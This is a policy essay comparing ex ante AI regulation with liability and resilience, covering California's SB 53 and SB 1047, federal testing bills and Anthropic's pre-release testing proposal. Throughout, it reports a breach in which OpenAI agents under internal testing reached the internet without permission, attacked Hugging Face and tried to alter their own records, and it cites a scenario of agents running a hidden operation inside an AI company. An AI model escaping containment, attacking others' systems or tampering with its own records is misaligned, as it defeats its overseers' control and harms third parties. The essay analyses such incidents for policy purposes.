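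The Hugging Face breach happened six months after SB 53 came into force. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act did not apply to the breach, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers this a mistake.

The reason is the definition of a "critical safety incident", which California, New York and Illinois share. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means enormous damage or dozens of casualties. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring is the only category that doesn't require harm. The deception must still show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased, and it doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Lawyers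 could argue about whether the agents' attempts to alter their own records would qualify.

The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois wouldn't have helped much, even if the incident had qualified. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on 20 July and announced it the next day. A report would have been due on 23 July under a 72-hour rule and on 4 August under California's 15-day rule, both after the announcement. To give officials a useful warning, the law would have had to require a report in late May, when staff saw agents on the internet without permission but nobody had been hurt.

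California's legislators chose the narrow definition deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists their changes to the bill, including limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm" and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. A law that covers only incidents that cause injury will leave out most near misses. There is still a reasonable case for a narrow definition, because an office that receives thousands of reports about trivial misbehaviour may overlook a serious one.

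On 15 November, four months after the breach, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to his office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required more of developers before any harm occurred. Early drafts, such as the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), let developers decide whether they could make a "positive safety determination" about a model. The final version would instead have required them to take reasonable care to avoid critical harm, which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage, or comparably grave harm.

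Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut it down completely, along with any modified copies under the developer's control. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm. Even if no one had been hurt, the attorney general could have asked a court to order compliance with these duties, or to impose a fine if a violation posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

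SB 1047 would also have defined incidents more broadly. A developer would have had to report a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The agents that OpenAI's staff saw in May might have met that test. The shutdown duty would have added less, because OpenAI could already switch its agents off, but its staff hadn't recognised that they needed to.

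Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. The narrower act he signed a year later still applies only to models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

His objection looks stronger now. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic employee clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, which the state laws also count. A leading developer can therefore release a leading model that none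 of the three state laws covers. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, and its most powerful models may exceed the threshold. But a company that wanted to avoid the duties could train more efficiently and stay below it.

The EU is better placed because its threshold is ten times lower and the Commission can designate models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out the act to affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

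The count of operations has no obvious replacement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt voluntary limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because it doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

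### Testing and approval in Washington

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, and the Trump administration has tried to discourage states from passing their own. In December 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

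The executive order of June 2026 moved partly in the other direction by calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In the virus example, officials would have time to find the danger for themselves and perhaps persuade the developer to wait. But the developer could decline to take part, and the order creates no power to block a release. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, it had to use export controls. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell how much testing takes place.

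In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that refused to take part could not deploy its model, and would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day if it did. However, the bill does not specify a test result that would keep a model off the market, so a developer that cooperated could apparently release a model that had done badly. The programme would mostly gather evidence, which the department would use to propose a permanent system to Congress.

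In September 2026 the two senators pressed for a vote, citing the recent hacks and arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes opposition from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who warned against smothering American innovation, and from President Trump, who called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. It also mentions a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require AI systems to have a "kill switch" for people to use. That requirement would revive part of SB 1047.

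Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would go further than Hawley and Blumenthal. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and that an independent auditor confirm each model meets them before it is released to the public. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, automated self-improvement, and agents that escape from secure test environments.

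Cantwell's audit would be preventive because an auditor would check a model against government standards before anybody could use it. An Illinois auditor will check after the fact whether a company followed its own rules. But Cantwell's framework is a set of principles from a member of the minority party, not a bill. It doesn't specify what the standards would require, and weak standards would let dangerous models through with official approval.

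### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has proposed giving the government power over model releases. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, alongside the company's legislative proposal. He explains that he previously favoured transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and detailed rules might have missed them. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and compares frontier models to aircraft, which need safety certification before they can carry passengers.

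Under the proposal, models above a certain amount of computing power would have to undergo testing by a qualified third party for four dangers:

1. cyberattacks;
2. biological weapons;
3. loss of control;
4. automated research that could speed up the other three.

If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government had authorised and inspected. To limit abuse, the power would apply only to those four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. In the virus example, the developer's opinion of the risk would no longer determine whether the release went ahead.

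*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and accept embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has started to work with some voluntarily. A speed limit would stop AI systems from fully taking over the work of improving AI, and the last principle is to control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

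*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability, and that a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. Amodei also says liability alone would not be enough. Mowshowitz, a blogger who considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, agrees with him on all of this.

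Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He questioned whether a chief executive in that position should have so much influence over the rules. Compulsory testing would cost a small developer a larger share of its revenue than it would cost Anthropic, and a slower race could protect whoever is ahead. But the proposal would also let an official keep Anthropic's products off the market, which is a real risk for a company that depends on selling new models. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to examine who sets the threshold and who accredits the testers, but it doesn't show that the testing would fail.

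A more basic problem is that most of these proposals try to stop a model at release. That makes sense for a model that would help an amateur make a virus, because the amateur needs access to it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was testing them internally. A government that could block only releases would have had nothing to block in July, or in Cotra's scenario, where agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Cantwell's standards and Amodei's November principles at least extend to development. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have seen the security alert on 27 June and objected when staff let the test continue, but would have needed the authority to stop the test or quick access to someone who had it.

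## Would regulators do better than courts and markets?

An official who can stop a test or block a release may use that power badly or too slowly. This concern was publicly disputed in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face could take over machines across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

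Amodei wanted companies to accept embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek a deal with authoritarian ones. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so he also suggested an exemption. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for anything in return. He said they wanted antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). According to Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he also told them to stop pretending they needed an approval process that "supersedes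 product liability", the law that makes companies pay for harm from defective products.

Sacks thinks safety is a company's basic duty, which it shouldn't offer in exchange for legal favours. He argues that if a company sells something dangerous, its victims can sue and its customers can leave. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports that Sacks opposes an agency to approve AI models, comparing it to the offices where American drivers wait for their licences. He expects models to wait in long queues for approval while Chinese companies face no such delay. He also thinks AI is too powerful for only a few to control.

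Sacks told Bloomberg that transparency and audit standards would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026). Two days later he said no new regulation was needed, according to Rozen (2026), in *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by ‘fear-mongering playbook’*.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI companies, agrees that they should pay for the damage they cause. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) objects only to the conclusion that there should therefore be no regulation. He says aviation has and needs both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, medicines and financial services also have government standards, checks, incident reports and liability.

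Product liability would also do less than Sacks suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that since 1998, influential guidance for American judges has treated design flaws more like negligence than strict liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that courts mostly didn't count software as a product unless it came inside a physical one. OpenAI hadn't sold anyone the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so a claim over that breach would probably have to rest on some other law.

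Sacks's point about approval superseding liability is stronger, because that has happened. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that Food and Drug Administration approval of a medical device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a medicine whose label the same agency had approved. The device law, unlike the medicine law, contained a clause overriding state requirements. Congress could likewise require approval for AI models and still allow lawsuits, which Amodei has since asked for.

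### What officials know

Weil argues that officials are badly placed to write rules for frontier AI because the companies understand the technology much better. A developer that expected to pay for harm would probably follow the obviously worthwhile rules anyway. For the rest, officials have to estimate the danger and each rule's cost and benefit, and they will make some rules too strict and others too lax.

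Officials may intervene even when there is no agency. *AI #173*, a newsletter, describes what led to the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Amazon had told officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The officials called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to withdraw the model. They complained that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough, and imposed the controls late on a Friday afternoon. An agency with its own testers and a published standard would have been better able to settle the dispute, whoever was right about the jailbreak.

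Courts also lack expertise. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges and juries can rely on expert witnesses, but that many leading AI researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, thinks neither government nor litigation is enough alone and proposes licensing AI engineers, who would set and enforce their own professional standards. Engineers who could lose their licence for following a reckless order might find it easier to refuse. But the people at OpenAI who let the July test continue did so despite having the relevant knowledge.

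An approval process can also make the company supply the knowledge that regulators need. In the US, a drug company has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that its drug is safe and works. The agency's scientists don't run most of the trials, but they judge whether the evidence is good enough. This is easier than designing the drug, provided that trials can show whether it is safe and works.

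How well regulators would do with AI depends on the danger. A laboratory can test whether a model gives an amateur useful help with a virus, but no existing test can show that a model that behaves well during testing will keep doing so afterwards. An agency asked to certify this would have to accept weak evidence or approve nothing. But an official doesn't need to understand how a model works internally to require that a test be stopped when the AI agents in it reach the internet without permission.

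### Who watches the agency?

When Marcus told a Senate hearing in 2023 that the United States needed a new agency for AI, Senator Josh Hawley replied that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". He suggested instead letting anyone harmed by AI sue. Marcus said that lawsuits could take a decade or more and would in some ways be slower than Congress. Hawley said that the threat of a lawsuit alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for a hundred billion dollars. He has since moved towards Marcus's position, and now supports compulsory government testing as well as liability.

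Hawley's worry has some basis even in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration had let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. One of the planes crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency relied on a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 another crash killed 157 people.

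The threat of damages didn't make Boeing careful enough either, though the crisis cost the company roughly $20 billion. Van der Merwe and colleagues think courts are harder to capture than an agency, because a company would have to influence many judges in many states. But companies also lobby legislatures to limit lawsuits. If companies can weaken either regulation or liability, that is a reason to have both.

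Flying has become very safe, even with a flawed regulator. In *Airline Safety* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide between 1968 and 1977, and one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, an improvement of about 39 times. Regulation doesn't explain all of this, because engines and navigation improved and airlines feared lawsuits and losing passengers. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with the idea that capture makes regulation useless.

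A captured agency does the most harm if its approval protects a company from lawsuits or persuades the public to stop worrying. These risks are reasons to keep companies liable even after approval, publish the evidence behind each approval, and have someone other than the developer choose the testers.

### Dangers missing from the list

Tran's warning that no list of risks can be complete applies to agencies too, since an agency might spend years checking for the wrong dangers. The definition of an incident in California's law, for example, left out the Hugging Face breach. Tran sees some promise in regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a system under an official's supervision and both learn from the results, but companies can't safely use a sandbox to discover a danger that might escape from it.

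A general duty to show that something is safe can catch a danger nobody listed. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She worried first about nerve damage and only later about pregnancy. In November 1961 the manufacturer withdrew the drug in West Germany after doctors linked it to severe birth defects.

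Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, perhaps half of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where some mothers had received samples during trials or obtained the drug abroad. At West Germany's rate, the United States would have had about 16,000.

Kelsey could hold the drug back because of a law passed after an earlier disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic without checking whether the solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. The law didn't require such a check. The government could prosecute only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. The fine was about $26,000. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

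Thalidomide is good evidence for prior approval, but weaker evidence that prior approval would stop an AI catastrophe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, delayed the drug without knowing that it caused birth defects. Her delay worked because other countries had already approved the drug, and the birth defects appeared there before she had approved it in the United States. If an AI disaster reached every country at once, a country that delayed approval would have no earlier harm abroad to learn from.

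### What slow approval costs

Sacks is right that queues can be harmful. After thalidomide, Congress also required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to 16, and he concluded that patients lost more from missing and late medicines than they gained by avoiding useless ones. Fewer new drugs appeared in some other countries too, so the law probably didn't cause the whole fall. Peltzman's finding also concerns the new requirement to prove that a drug works, whereas Kelsey had used the older safety requirement.

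Understaffing caused some of the delay. Since 1992 American drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals have become faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to medicines saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their highest estimate of the loss from unsafe drugs approved in that period was 56,000 years. Even on the least favourable figures, faster review saved a net 84,000 years of life, and drugs still needed approval. A well-staffed AI agency could likewise shorten Sacks's queues, and it would have only a handful of frontier developers to oversee.

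An agency may still be too cautious. Officials who approve a harmful drug can expect angry questions from Congress, while people who die waiting for a useful one seldom know whom to blame. This bias does the most damage if an agency regulates ordinary products. Some excess caution would be easier to justify if the agency regulated only models that might cause a catastrophe.

An agency may also ignore dangers outside its remit. Weil says that the rules imposed on American nuclear power since 1974 have almost entirely stifled it, though it is much safer than coal. A widely used estimate, based on European data, is that coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03. A large reactor produces roughly 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with one would save about 200 lives a year. Slower growth in demand and high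 interest rates also discouraged utilities from building reactors, so the regulators are responsible for only some of the lost lives. An AI agency would make the same mistake if it considered only the harm a model might do and ignored the cures it might help to find.

### Small companies and foreign ones

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sacks says the same of Anthropic. The worry is reasonable. If testing and paperwork cost every company $50 million, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

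Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain revenue or level of spending on training. This answers much of the complaint about competition, but it leaves a safety gap if an exempt company can build a dangerous model. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which chains probably find easier to follow. Restaurants are much cheaper to open than AI companies, so the comparison doesn't show that many developers would survive an approval process.

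Liability has the opposite bias, because a small company with little to lose in court might take risks that Google wouldn't. Compulsory insurance could correct this, but it would again burden small companies most.

Regulation can also move the danger abroad. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that if the United States paused and China didn't, the risk of rogue AI might come from Chinese models, which would eventually overtake American ones. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules than the United States in some areas, such as labelling AI-generated content. But a labelling rule wouldn't stop a Chinese developer from losing control of a model.

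A country can require approval for any model sold to its citizens, just as the FDA requires it for imported medicines. A company that moved abroad to avoid the rule would lose those customers. The rule wouldn't protect anyone from a disaster that began in a foreign laboratory, but neither would an American lawsuit, and Weil concedes that liability needs international agreement too. The objection is strongest against a long halt by one country and weak against precautions that take little time, such as isolating a dangerous test.

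### Resilience instead of prediction

If nobody can predict dangers well, preparing to cope with them may be better than trying to prevent them. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made this case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with unexpected dangers and recovering from them). For example, a town that spends its money on hospitals and emergency crews instead of a flood wall can respond to fires and epidemics as well as floods. Wildavsky thought people should anticipate the dangers they understand well and rely mainly on resilience for the rest. He also warned that a society that forbids every trial that might go wrong can't learn from those trials.

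In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to change how they work before they can rely on it. That would give people time to find and fix problems. They think rules based on predicting AI's risks suit it poorly, since the risks are hard to know before people use it. They think liability does better, but causes can be hard to prove and lawsuits may discourage useful work.

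So they recommend resilience, including better defences against cyberattacks, reporting of incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose confining powerful AI to a few companies, because then one failure could do enormous damage. Some of their measures are themselves ex ante obligations, such as a duty to report incidents whether or not anybody has suffered harm. They disagree with Amodei mainly about whether officials should be able to hold a model back.

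Resilience works only if someone is able to recover. In 1980 the philosopher Robert Goodin objected to trial and error with nuclear power because he thought the method suitable only when people can expect errors to be small and can recognise and correct them quickly. Wildavsky replied that avoiding trials has dangers of its own, which is true, but no one can recover from extinction. Hospitals, backup systems and vaccines can stop some disasters, such as those caused by a pathogen or an attack on the power grid, from becoming permanent. They offer little protection once an AI system controls the people and machines that would carry out the recovery.

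Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such a system is a distant and speculative danger, because people won't let AI make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. The Hugging Face breach weakens this argument. OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was still testing them, so slow adoption by everyone else gave no protection.

The two also stated a limit to their view in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they published in November 2025 with several forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI able to match people at essentially all mental work would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that audits and incident reports would be useful. For the most dangerous systems, then, the case for resilience rests on the need to prepare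 for failure as well as on doubts about forecasts, and it is compatible with some limits set in advance.

### Which should come first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues say they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one. Besides the judgment-proof problem, they point out that courts are bad at handling widely shared harms, such as election interference. An agency can also impose the same precautions on every developer, including the one that most underestimates the danger. Lawsuits would fill the gap until a good agency existed, and would then encourage companies to do more than the rules required.

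Weil would rely mainly on liability and use other tools to cover its gaps. He contrasts AI with climate change. A government can tax carbon because each tonne does roughly the same damage, although nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks the danger created by an AI company's decision is much harder to estimate beforehand, but any harm is easier to trace to its source afterwards, so he favours lawsuits over taxes and rules. He accepts, however, that publishing a model's weights may need direct regulation, and that governments may have to help developers protect their models from foreign spies.

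Like a regulator's licensing rule, Weil's compulsory insurance would require someone to approve a model before its release, though usually an insurer instead of an official. But an insurer has no financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one that would kill everyone. The case for a public decision is therefore stronger for the worst harms, even though officials have their own reasons to decide badly.

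In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson (1990) showed why a government might want both liability and regulation. Negligence liability works well if companies know how much care a court will demand. If they don't, they may take too little care or too much, and a regulator can correct some of these mistakes.

Suppose a developer can test a model for three, six or nine months, at a cost of $1 billion a month, and has enough money to pay for any harm the model causes. The developer doesn't know how much testing a court would consider reasonable. It estimates that, if harm occurs, the chance of being found negligent is 40% after three months of testing, 35% after six and 30% after nine.

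| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $3 billion | $12 billion | $15 billion | $7.8 billion |
| 6 months | $6 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | $8.1 billion |
| 9 months | $9 billion | $4.5 billion | $13.5 billion | $10.4 billion |

Six months is best for society, but the developer stops after three. A legal minimum of six months would solve the problem. So would a clear statement that courts will expect six months, because a developer that stopped at three would then face the full $12 billion of expected harm.

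Uncertainty can also make the developer too careful. If it were sure to lose in court after three months of testing, 60% likely to lose after six and sure to win after nine, it would test for nine months. A legal minimum wouldn't correct that, but courts could by treating compliance with a well-designed standard as reasonable care.

Kolstad and his colleagues found that when companies face both regulation and lawsuits, the regulator should set its minimum standard lower than it would if there were no lawsuits. Fear of a judgment makes companies do more than the minimum, so the regulator doesn't have to require everything. This approach suits most AI harms, and it answers part of Weil's complaint that officials know too little, since setting a modest minimum requires less knowledge than setting a perfect one. But if a catastrophe would leave no working courts, companies have no judgment to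 fear. The regulator would then have to set the minimum as high as it would without liability, even though these are the risks it has the least evidence about.
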